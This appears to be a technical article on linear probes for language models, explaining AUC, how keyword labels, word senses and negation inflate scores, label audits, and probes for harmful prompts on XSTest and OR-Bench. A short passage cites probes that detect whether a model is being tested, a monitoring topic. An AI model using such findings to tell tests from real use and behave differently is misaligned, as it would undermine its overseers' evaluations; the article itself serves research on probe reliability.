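# Testing what a linear probe has measured: keyword labels, word senses, negation and linear separability

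## What a linear probe is and what its AUC measures

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network, now usually a language model, to detect a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or whether a message describes an illness. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers then test the probe on new texts and report its AUC, a number between 0 and 1. They often take a high AUC as evidence that the model represents the property.

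*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (one fixed vector per word). The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares its classifiers to thermometers, since thermometers can take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. In that paper's test on ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer probed.

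### From a text to one vector

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position, each layer adds the outputs of two components to the running vector: an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The activation of a token at a given layer is this running total, a list of several thousand numbers. The token "cold" starts from the same vector in "a bad cold" and in "cold soup", so any difference between its two activations comes from what the layers have added based on the surrounding words.

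A text of 40 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 1,280 such activations. A probe normally takes one vector per text, so the researcher has to choose a layer and a way of pooling the tokens. The most common choice is the activation of the last token, because in most current language models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this reason for using it. The main alternative is the mean of the activations over all tokens.

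The choice of layer and token position can determine how well a probe scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separate test prompts from ordinary use in six models. When the probes read only the last token, five of the six did best in the middle or later layers. The probe for the sixth model, Nemotron3-49B, worked in the first few layers and scored near chance in the rest, so for that model the paper adds a readout that averages the probe's score over all prompt tokens. For a linear probe, this is equivalent to scoring the averaged activation. A poor score from one layer and one pooling rule is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole.

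If someone tries 32 layers and reports the best test score, that score is partly due to luck. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoided this by choosing a layer in advance, a little before the middle of each model. In a later sweep over ten depths, the AUC at that layer was within 0.004 of the best one, on average over their concepts.

### Fitting the probe

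Once each text has become a vector h, the probe gives it a score:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a text's activations lie along it.

There are two usual ways to find w. The first is to subtract the average activation of the negative texts from the average activation of the positive texts. This difference of class means requires no optimisation. The constant b can then place a score of zero halfway between the two averages, as in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026). The second is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the training labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty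 on large weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two classes, whereas logistic regression uses every training activation and can find a better separating direction when the centres are a poor guide.

In a toy example, activations have two coordinates, and the class means differ by 1 on each. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variance 9 for the first and 1 for the second. The difference of means weights both coordinates equally, even though the first is noisier, and reaches an AUC of about 0.67. Dividing each weight by its coordinate's variance raises the AUC to about 0.77. Under these assumptions, logistic regression converges to this second direction given enough data. Sadeghi and Becker call it the covariance-adjusted discriminant.

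With real activations, the weights of a logistic probe can be much less stable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions fitted on different halves of the same set of topics. For English texts and last-token activations in one small model, the agreement was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression. According to the paper, this ranking may depend on its choice of layer and its fixed penalty. So it would be a mistake to treat the fitted w as *the* direction of the concept.

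When a probe has several thousand weights and only a few hundred training texts, some w will almost always separate those texts perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a score on the training texts is nearly useless. Kantamneni and colleagues tune their probes on validation data and compute the AUC on separate test sets, which have at least 100 examples and 1,945 on average.

### AUC as a contest between pairs

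AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve in question, the receiver operating characteristic (hence the variant AUROC), plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. A more useful definition comes from radiology. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a probe, AUC is the probability that a random positive text scores above a random negative text, with ties counting half:

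AUC = (pairs the positive wins + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a probe for illness gives three positive texts the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and three negative texts the scores 1.0, 0.2 and −1.5. Matching each positive text with each negative text makes nine pairs.

| | Negative: 1.0 | Negative: 0.2 | Negative: −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive: 1.0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
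| Positive: 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The entries add up to 7.5, and 7.5 / 9 gives an AUC of 0.83. Six texts are far too few for a real test. There are 20 ways to place three positives in a ranking of six, and one of them puts all three on top, so a probe with no skill would get a perfect AUC one time in 20. Hanley and McNeil also worked out approximate standard errors and the sample sizes needed for a reliable estimate, and probing work could make more use of both.

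An AUC of 1 means that every positive text scores higher than every negative one, so a threshold can divide the two groups without error. The two sets of activations are then called linearly separable. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. Activations can still contain the information when a probe's AUC is 0.5, because a single direction can fail where a curved boundary would succeed. For example, if the illness texts all score near zero and the others split evenly between high and low scores, the AUC is 0.5 but the classes are still easy to tell apart.

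An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe ranks pairs wrongly more often than correctly. Reversing the sign of w in the example turns every win into a loss and lowers the AUC to 1.5 / 9, or 0.17, although the activations have not changed. A probe with an AUC of 0.03 separates the classes as well as one with an AUC of 0.97, but with the sign reversed. In practice, AUCs below 0.5 tend to occur when a probe is applied to new data. For example, if the illness texts were longer than the others in the training set but shorter in the test set, a probe that learned to track length will rank the test texts in reverse. The low AUC is then a sign that the probe tracked something other than illness, not that information is missing from the activations. This does not justify choosing the sign after seeing the test labels, which can make a useless probe with an AUC of 0.45 appear useful at 0.55.

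### Why the threshold drops out

The constant b appears in both scores of every pair, so it cancels when they are compared. Adding 10 to every score, for example, doesn't change the AUC. Accuracy does depend on b, because it counts how many texts fall on the right side of a cut-off. The probe in the example has an AUC of 0.83 whatever the value of b. With the cut-off at zero, it classifies four of the six texts correctly. Lowering b by 0.3 raises that to five. Lowering b by 3 instead makes the probe classify every text as negative, so only three are correct.

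Accuracy depends on the mix of classes. If 95 texts in 100 are negative, a classifier that labels every text negative is 95% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5 because every positive-negative pair is a tie. This is a good reason to prefer AUC for comparing probes. AUC is less useful for judging a probe that will be used as an alarm, because the operator must still pick a threshold. A probe may rank new texts perfectly while a threshold chosen on earlier texts puts them all in the same class.

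### Four claims that one number has to carry

Belinkov observes that researchers have taken good probing performance to indicate the quality of a representation, its readability or the extractability of information from it, often without defining any of these terms. For an illness probe with an AUC of 0.95, it helps to keep four claims apart:

1. A linear classifier can predict these labels from these activations.
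2. The model represents the concept of illness.
3. The model uses that representation in producing its output.
4. Some method, such as fine-tuning, has improved the representation.

The AUC directly supports only the claim about predicting labels, and that only for texts like those in the test set.

To conclude from this that the model represents the concept, one has to know that the labels follow the concept and that nothing else in the texts follows the labels. Barez and colleagues count "establishing information presence" among the proper uses of a probe, but they also warn that a probe can succeed by detecting features that only correlate with its target. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which concerns conflicts between instructions, reports a peak score of 0.97 for one of its probes and compares it with a classifier that had only surface features of the prompts. The probe's 17-point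 improvement over that classifier is substantial, but a reader who compared the probe with chance would credit the activations with far more. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes the general point that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning until one knows how well the input alone predicts the target. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had earlier raised the possibility that the probe itself has learned the task.

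An AUC of 1.000 means that the probe's scores completely separate the two sets of prompts in question. It doesn't establish which distinction separates them, since the sets may differ in topic or format as well as in the behaviour under study. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking an AUC of 1.000 to mean that the model's internal state encodes the distinction "without any ambiguity".

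Testing whether a model uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark scaled a probe direction so that adding it would change the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the probe. They then added it inside the model and checked whether the model's own output shifted from "false" to "true". Results from this kind of test vary. In work discussed by Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to guide changes to a language model's activations, which improved its performance on sentences chosen to test number agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes detected well and found that the model's performance did not necessarily fall by much. Sadeghi and Becker compared detection with steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output, in three models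 and for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. The best directions for steering were closer to the plain difference of means than the best directions for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The toy case above suggests why, since avoiding noisy coordinates improves detection but may not improve steering.

A safety filter that only needs to raise an alarm doesn't require the claim about use, as Barez and colleagues point out. The claim about improvement always requires a comparison with the AUC on the unmodified activations, using the same texts and labels. Kantamneni and colleagues made such a comparison for sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Across 113 datasets, adding probes on these features to a set of ordinary probes slightly lowered the average score under standard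 conditions, though many of the added probes would have looked respectable on their own.

If the illness probe's labels come from a list of words such as "cold" and "fever", the probe may detect only those words. Because "cold" has several senses, a text about cold soup can be labeled positive. Negation can also cause wrong labels, since "no fever" contains a listed word but denies the illness. The original activations may already separate the two classes, which leaves a new method nothing to improve. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model, may reach the same AUC.

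## Labelling by keyword and what it does to the score

Training and testing a probe takes hundreds or thousands of labelled texts, and the quickest way to label them is to search for words. For an illness probe, a researcher might list "cold", "fever" and "flu" and label every text that contains one of them as positive. Anyone who applies the same list to the same texts will get the same keyword labels. The search also returns the position of each match, so it can label single tokens as easily as whole texts, whereas a person would have to go through every text word by word.

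Reading every text to label it soon becomes impractical. In *KeySI*, Zhu, Chen and Faust (2026) argue that searching a collection by hand for relevant documents takes about as much effort as labelling many of them. Their tool turns groups of keywords into labelled documents for fine-tuning a model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) wanted labels for more than 33,000 concepts across more than a trillion tokens, so they trained a separate model to label the text in chunks.

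Keyword labels produce both false positives and false negatives. Texts that use a listed word in another sense, such as "cold soup", or in a denial, such as "no fever", count as positive. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who lists "baseball" under sports and retrieves a crime report about vandalism with a baseball bat. "Temperature 39.5, aching all over, in bed since Sunday" describes an ill patient without using any listed word, and it counts as negative only because the researcher has treated every text without a match as a negative example.

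### A worked example with 1,000 clinic notes

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes (the numbers are invented) and the concept is "the patient is ill". Careful readers find that 500 notes describe an ill patient and 500 do not. Of the notes about ill patients, 350 contain the word "cold", "fever" or "flu". Fifty of the other notes also contain one of these words, but 30 use it in another sense and 20 negate it.

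| | Contains a keyword | No keyword | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is ill | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Patient is not ill | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The concept labels follow the rows of this table and the keyword labels follow the columns.

Now suppose we have two classifiers. The keyword counter gives a note a score of 1 if it contains a keyword and 0 otherwise. The concept reader gives 1 to every note about an ill patient and 0 to every other note.

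When a score takes only two values, the AUC depends on just two numbers: the true positive rate t, which is the share of positives that score 1, and the false positive rate f, which is the share of negatives that score 1. A random positive beats a random negative with probability t(1 − f). The two tie, at 1 or at 0, with probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f). Counting ties as half gives

AUC = t(1 − f) + ½[tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)] = ½(1 + t − f)

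The keyword counter has t = 350/500 = 0.70 and f = 50/500 = 0.10 against the concept labels, so its AUC is 0.80. Its AUC against the keyword labels is 1 by construction. The concept reader gives a 1 to 350 of the 400 notes with a keyword (t = 0.875) and to 150 of the 600 notes without one (f = 0.25), so its AUC against the keyword labels is 0.81.

| | AUC against keyword labels | AUC against concept labels |
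|---|---|---|
| Keyword counter | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Concept reader | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Choosing between the two by AUC against keyword labels would favour the keyword counter, although it misses 150 ill patients and the concept reader misses none. Testing on held-out notes doesn't reveal the problem, because their labels come from the same list. Collecting more notes doesn't help either, since a probe trained on more keyword labels only learns the list better.

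A better keyword list reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the researcher improves the list until it mislabels only 25 ill notes and 25 others. The concept reader would then score 0.95 against the keyword labels, and the keyword counter would still score 1.00. The two classifiers would agree on 950 of the 1,000 notes, so only comparisons involving the other 50 could show which classifier a probe resembles.

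### Why random errors do less harm

It is tempting to treat wrong labels as noise that lowers every score a little. For random errors this is correct, and there is an exact formula. Let a be the share of wrong labels among the texts labelled positive, and b the share among the texts labelled negative. Then

observed AUC − ½ = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − ½)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove this for any scoring rule. To see where it comes from, draw one text labelled positive and one labelled negative, and write A for the true AUC. With probability (1 − a)(1 − b) both labels are right, and the first text wins with probability A. With probability ab both labels are wrong, so the first text is really the negative one and wins with probability 1 − A. In all other cases the two texts belong to the same true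 class, and the first wins half the time. Adding these up gives

observed AUC = (1 − a)(1 − b)A + ab(1 − A) + ½[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] = (1 − a − b)A + ½(a + b)

and subtracting ½ from both sides gives the formula.

In the clinic, 50 of the 400 positive labels are wrong, so a = 0.125. Of the 600 negative labels, 150 are wrong, so b = 0.25. The factor 1 − a − b is therefore 0.625, and the concept reader's true AUC of 1 falls to 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.8125, shown as 0.81 in the table.

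Because the factor is the same for every classifier, random errors pull all AUCs towards 0.5 and leave their order unchanged. Given enough data, a researcher who picks the probe with the highest observed AUC still picks the best one. Menon and colleagues conclude that one can optimise AUC on corrupted labels without knowing a or b, although this takes more data as a + b approaches 1. When a + b equals 1, the two labelled groups are identical mixtures of the true classes, so the labels give no information about which class an example belongs to.

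The values of a and b depend on both the list and how common the concept is. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 notes describe an ill patient, and the list still matches 70% of those notes and 10% of the others. It labels 130 notes positive, but only 35 of them describe an ill patient. Against these labels, even a perfect concept reader would have an AUC of 0.63.

### Why keyword errors behave differently

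The formula gives the wrong answer for the keyword counter. The counter's true AUC is 0.80, so random errors at the clinic's rates would reduce it to 0.69, well below the concept reader's 0.81, but its actual AUC against the keyword labels is 1.00.

The derivation assumed that mislabelled texts are typical of their true class. For example, a healthy patient's note with a wrong label should score, on average, like any other healthy patient's note. The concept reader meets this assumption because it gives all healthy patients' notes the same score. The keyword counter violates it completely. Among healthy patients' notes, it gives a 1 only to the 50 that the list wrongly labels positive, and among ill patients' notes, it gives a 0 only to the 150 that the list misses.

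Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, extend the theory to errors whose probability varies from text to text. They prove that maximising AUC on the corrupted labels still works for a broad family of such errors, including errors that become more likely as cases become more borderline, which they consider a reasonable model of human labelling. The proof requires that, for every text, the chances of mislabelling it if it is positive and if it is negative add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the label no longer depends on the true class.

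Keyword labels break this condition on every text. If a note contains "fever", the list labels it positive whether or not the patient is ill, so the chance of an error is 0 if the patient is ill and 1 if not. For a note without a keyword, the chances are reversed. The guarantee that covers errors by tired or hesitant human labellers therefore does not cover errors by a word list. This also calls for care with methods such as the one in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019), which draws on the theory of AUC optimisation from corrupted labels.

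A probe can easily learn the errors in keyword labels. Every occurrence of "fever" starts from the same vector, so later activations at that position probably still encode the word. When a probe averages activations over a text, a listed word shifts the average in a fairly consistent direction, which a linear classifier is well suited to detecting. Relying on this shift lowers the training error on every note, including the mislabelled ones.

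Since a true AUC can't exceed 1, the formula for random errors also caps the observed AUC at 1 − ½(a + b), or 0.81 for the clinic. If a probe scores 0.95 against the keyword labels, too far above the cap for chance to explain, then within at least one true class it must tend to score notes with a keyword above notes without one. It may be detecting the keywords, or it may be responding to severity, if patients with a named fever or flu tend to be sicker than the other ill patients. Either way, the 0.95 doesn't measure how well the probe separates ill patients from healthy ones.

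### Positive labels without negatives

Sometimes a researcher has only positive labels. Suppose clinic staff correctly flagged 200 of the 500 ill notes and never looked at the other 800 notes. If the researcher treats those 800 as negative, the labels are positive-only. The machine-learning literature calls training on such data positive-unlabelled learning. Every positive label is correct, so a = 0, but 300 of the 800 supposed negatives are ill, so b = 0.375. The concept reader's AUC is again 0.81.

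Menon and colleagues also treat the case in which the unlabelled texts are a separate sample from the whole population. Here b is the share of positives in the population, and a perfect classifier has an observed AUC of 1 − b/2. That is 0.75 if half the population is positive and 0.975 if one text in twenty is, so for rare concepts the missing labels lower the score only slightly.

All of this assumes that the labelled positives are a random sample of the true positives. If the staff had found their 200 notes by searching for "fever" and discarding the false matches, every flagged note would contain that word. A probe could then score well by detecting "fever", just as it could with keyword labels, even though the labels would have perfect precision.

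### Auditing the labels

An audit compares the labels with careful human judgements on a sample of texts. The auditor first writes down what counts as the concept. For the clinic, this means deciding whether a note about last month's flu describes an ill patient. The auditor then draws separate samples of notes with and without a keyword. If positives are likely to be rare among the notes without a keyword, the auditor can sample more heavily where another rough indicator, such as a diagnosis code, suggests illness, and later weight the results to match the full collection. The labellers should not see the keyword labels or the probe's scores, but the auditor should leave the keywords in the text, since deleting them would change the notes.

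Suppose the auditor draws 200 notes with a keyword and 200 without one, and the labellers judge 175 of the first group and 50 of the second to be about ill patients. Precision, the share of keyword positives that are correct, is 175/200 = 0.875, with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.91. The error rate among keyword negatives is 50/200 = 0.25, with an interval of about 0.20 to 0.31. These two results give a and b.

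Recall is the share of ill notes that the list catches. Because the two samples represent groups of different sizes, we multiply each group's size by its estimated share of ill notes. This gives 400 × 0.875 = 350 ill notes with a keyword and 600 × 0.25 = 150 without one. Recall is therefore 350/500 = 0.70, with an interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.75.

Almost all the uncertainty about recall comes from the notes without a keyword, and it grows quickly when the concept is rare. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 notes contain a keyword, and that only 2 of 200 sampled notes without one are about ill patients. The 95% interval for that share runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, so the list has missed between 26 and 339 notes about ill patients. With a precision of 0.875, recall could be from 0.56 to 0.94. An auditor who wants a useful estimate of recall should mostly label notes without a keyword.

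At least two people should label the same notes independently. Since they would sometimes agree by luck, the usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers agree on 90% of the 400 notes and each marks 225 as ill, their expected agreement by chance is 51%, and κ is 0.80. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more labellers. A low value often means that the concept is defined too vaguely. If so, the labellers should settle the disputed cases, revise the definition and label a fresh sample.

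### Measured errors of word lists and language-model judges

Instead of using a word list, a researcher can ask a language model whether each text expresses the concept. A language model can in principle handle word senses, negation and paraphrase, but it also makes errors. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested both approaches against human labels. It used 2,000 sentences from company reports and news for each of three topics (environmental, social and governance). Three experts labelled each sentence, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.87 and 0.93. A quarter of the sentences for each topic came from a keyword search, and the human labels were necessary because, for example, a sentence with the word "green" could be about a traffic light.

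For the word list, Hazenoot and colleagues calculated the share of each sentence's tokens that matched one of 16 terms for the topic, and fitted a logistic regression to that share. They also asked four language models with 8 to 31 billion parameters a yes-or-no question about each of 500 test sentences. The last column gives the accuracy of labelling all 2,000 sentences negative.

| Topic | Word list: precision | Word list: recall | Word list: accuracy | Language models: accuracy | All negative: accuracy |
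|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.67 |
| Social | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.60 |
| Governance | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.73 |

The recall figures make word lists look worse than they are, because the regression marks a sentence as positive only when listed words make up enough of it. A rule that accepts any single match would catch more positives, though probably with lower precision than in the table. Its recall, R, is the share of positive sentences that contain a listed word, and the AUC of the word-share score sets a minimum for it. A positive sentence with no listed word has the lowest possible score, so it can at best tie with a negative one, and the AUC is therefore at most ½(1 + R). R is then at least 0.76 for environmental sentences (AUC 0.88), 0.47 for social ones (0.73) and 0.54 for governance (0.77).

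The language models were clearly better than the word list on environmental and social sentences. On governance, the largest of them, Gemma-4-31B, labelled about 76% of sentences correctly, barely better than labelling everything negative. Only about half of the sentences it marked as positive concerned governance (*a* ≈ 0.5). If these errors were random, they would cap even a perfect detector's AUC at about 0.75. These are fairly small models and a stronger judge may well do better, but this result shows why researchers should check a judge separately for each concept.

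Even some of the human labels are disputable. In the environmental set, the experts gave a negative label to a sentence describing a company's commitment to a sustainable and environmentally conscious business. Hazenoot and colleagues found several such cases among the most confident errors of one of their detection methods, and suggest that new experts relabel them before anyone decides whether the method or the label is wrong.

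In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge for a whole probing study, labelling about 46,000 short texts for the presence of ambition, investigation, democracy or envy. They revised its instructions until it matched more than 90% of the human labels on a sample. Its final accuracy was 98% for ambition, 93% for envy, and 92% for both investigation and democracy.

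These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. For ambition and envy, four people labelled the sample with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, and the researchers removed the texts without a confident majority label, including 37 of the 397 ambition texts. If the judge did no better than chance on those 37, its accuracy for ambition would be about 94%. For investigation and democracy, only one person labelled the sample, so there is no measure of agreement. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that some examples were quite subjective and that they do not know how much error their student labellers introduced.

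A judge's errors are not random either. They depend on the text, so a probe can pick up whatever misled the judge. The risk is greatest when the judge is the model under study. A probe trained and tested on a model's own yes-or-no answers may learn to predict those answers, mistakes included. A high AUC would then show only that the model's answers can be predicted from its activations. Abdelwahab and colleagues reduced this risk by using labels from GPT-4o to probe models from three other families, although different models can still make the same mistakes.

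The same circularity can arise when a researcher uses a model to clean keyword labels. Zhu and colleagues' tool compares each retrieved document with the average embedding of every keyword group, and removes the document if its best match is not the group that retrieved it. This is sensible for their purpose of producing cleaner training data. If a researcher cleaned a probe's test set this way, using the activations of the model under test, the filter would tend to remove the texts that the model represents poorly, which would raise the AUC.

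## Words with several senses

"Cold" can refer to an illness, a low temperature or an unfriendly manner, and a word list treats all three alike. Linguists speak of polysemy when a word's senses are related and of homonymy when they are not, but computational work commonly uses "polysemy" for both. A language model also processes the surrounding text, so a probe on its activations can in principle distinguish these senses. Whether a given probe does so depends on where it reads the activations and on which senses its training texts contain.

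### How a model separates the senses

Like "cold", the word "bank" starts from the same vector whatever its sense, and different contexts can then give it different vectors, as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes the word form as supplying a set of candidate senses, which the context narrows to one.

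Most current models pass information only forwards, so a word's activations can reflect its sense only if the deciding words come before it. The sentences "My cold is getting worse" and "My cold soup is ready" are the same up to and including "cold", so the activations of "cold" are identical at every layer, and no probe that reads only that token can tell the senses apart. The probe has to read a token that comes after the deciding words, or average the activations over the text.

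Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured how far apart a word's senses lie in the activations of three models. They prepared pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, took the word's activation from each sentence, and calculated the cosine distance between the two activations. This distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The table gives the distances for homonyms, as means for GPT-2 Small and medians for the other two models, with layer numbers in brackets.

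| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 (0–3) | 0.22 (4–8) | 0.17 (9–11) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 (0–6) | 0.55 (7–16) | 0.48 (17–27) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 (0–14) | 0.63 (15–48) | 0.42 (49–63) |

Some of this distance is probably unrelated to word sense. In one example sentence, "The bank of the river was muddy", the model has read only "The" when it reaches "bank", so the word "river" cannot have affected the activation. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances in Llama (0.22 in the middle layers). But the reordered sentences share all their words, while the homonym pairs share few. A better control would use one sense of a word in two unrelated sentences.

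The fall in the late layers doesn't mean that the model has lost the distinction. When Scott and colleagues moved a homonym's late-layer activation from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. The match is high partly because few layers remain to change the prediction, but it was still 66% to 79% in the middle layers, where more remain. Cosine distance is also a poor guide to whether a probe can tell the senses apart, because it depends on all coordinates, while a probe can put its weight on the few that differ between senses.

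The word's identity also remains available in the activations while its senses separate. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover each input token from its activation. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the output. Performance on several tasks that depend on meaning, including text classification, also dipped in the middle layers. This seems to conflict with the middle-layer peak in the table, although the tasks concern whole texts rather than single words. Testing every layer is safer than assuming that the middle ones are best.

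Sparse autoencoders haven't reliably isolated senses either. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same sense and half with different senses. They counted a pair as correct if the autoencoder's most active feature for the word was the same in both sentences when the senses matched and different when they did not. In GPT-2 small, different senses produced different features more often from about the sixth of its 12 layers onwards.

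That measure can mislead on its own, because an autoencoder with random features would score almost perfectly on it while failing on nearly every same-sense pair. Across both kinds of pair, public autoencoders for GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M and Gemma2-2B were correct 66%, 51% and 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The GPT-2 autoencoder was correct on 94% of the same-sense pairs, which implies it was correct on only about 38% of the different-sense pairs. In the rest, the strongest feature was the same for both senses. Minegishi and colleagues caution that the strongest feature may not reflect meaning at all, so a probe that uses every feature, or the activations themselves, could do better.

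### Mixed senses in the labels and missing senses in the texts

A word with several senses can cause a probe to fail in two ways. First, keyword labels may count "cold soup" as illness, as in the clinic example, which trains the probe to detect the word. Second, every training text with "cold" may be about the illness. The labels are then all correct, but the training data has no examples of the word's other senses. The probe's AUC is accurate for similar texts, but the probe may mistake "cold" in a recipe for illness.

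In this toy example, the training texts use "cold" only for the illness, never for temperature. The first coordinate of an activation is 2 if the text contains "cold" and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the text describes an illness and 0 otherwise. The positive training texts are all at (2, 1), and the negative ones, which never use the word, are at (0, 0). The difference of means is w = (2, 1), so positives score 5, negatives score 0, and the halfway threshold is 2.5. A text about cold soup is at (2, 0) and scores 4, so the probe flags it, even though it ranks below every positive training text.

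With keyword labels that mix the senses equally, half the positive training texts are at (2, 0). The average of all the positive texts is (2, 0.5), and so is w. Illness texts with "cold" now score 4.5 and soup texts still score 4, so the gap between the senses has halved. Noise in real activations can easily hide a small gap.

Mixed labels need to be redone by sense, while a missing sense requires new negative texts that use the word in that sense. If half the negatives in the example are soup texts, w becomes (1, 1), which halves the weight on the word and leaves the weight on the illness unchanged.

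### Tests on XSTest and OR-Bench

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, is a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both classes use alarming words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and its unsafe counterpart is about killing a person, so a classifier that only checks for "kill" can't tell them apart. The safe prompts fall into ten types, including homonyms, figurative language, definitions and questions about historical events.

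In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest to train and test probes for harmful requests on four base models. The probes were logistic regressions on the average activation of a prompt's last eight tokens. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping the safe and unsafe versions of each type together, and tested each group with a probe trained on the other seven. This prevents a probe from scoring well just because its training data included the same type of prompt.

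He also trained four text-only classifiers. The best used sequences of three to five characters and reached an AUC of 0.728. One based on single words reached 0.679, and prompt length alone gave 0.508. All four probes beat the best text-only classifier in each of the eight groups. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had earlier found that simple word-count classifiers matched probes for malicious inputs and that both failed on new kinds of data.

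In a second test, Tsatsos trained each classifier on all of XSTest and applied it to 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench and 1,319 others that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation process judged safe. He also applied it to 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The last three columns show how many prompts each probe flagged at its default threshold, an estimated probability of one half that the prompt is unsafe. The OR-Bench AUC measures how well each probe separates the toxic prompts from those judged safe.

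| Classifier | XSTest AUC | OR-Bench AUC | Toxic prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – | – |

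The XSTest results are good evidence that the probes detect more than individual words. They are weaker evidence about word senses, because only one of the eight groups consists of homonyms and the AUCs are averages over all eight. On OR-Bench, the advantage over the text-only classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The OR-Bench labels come from moderation rather than independent judgement, so some of the false alarms may be labelling errors, though there would have to be a great many such errors to explain false-alarm rates of 29 to 42%.

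The study's main purpose was to test whether a probe still works after further training changes the model. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to an instruction-tuned version and to a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Changes in the activations at right angles to the probe's weights don't affect its scores, which may explain part of this result.

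### Why a good ranking can come with many false alarms

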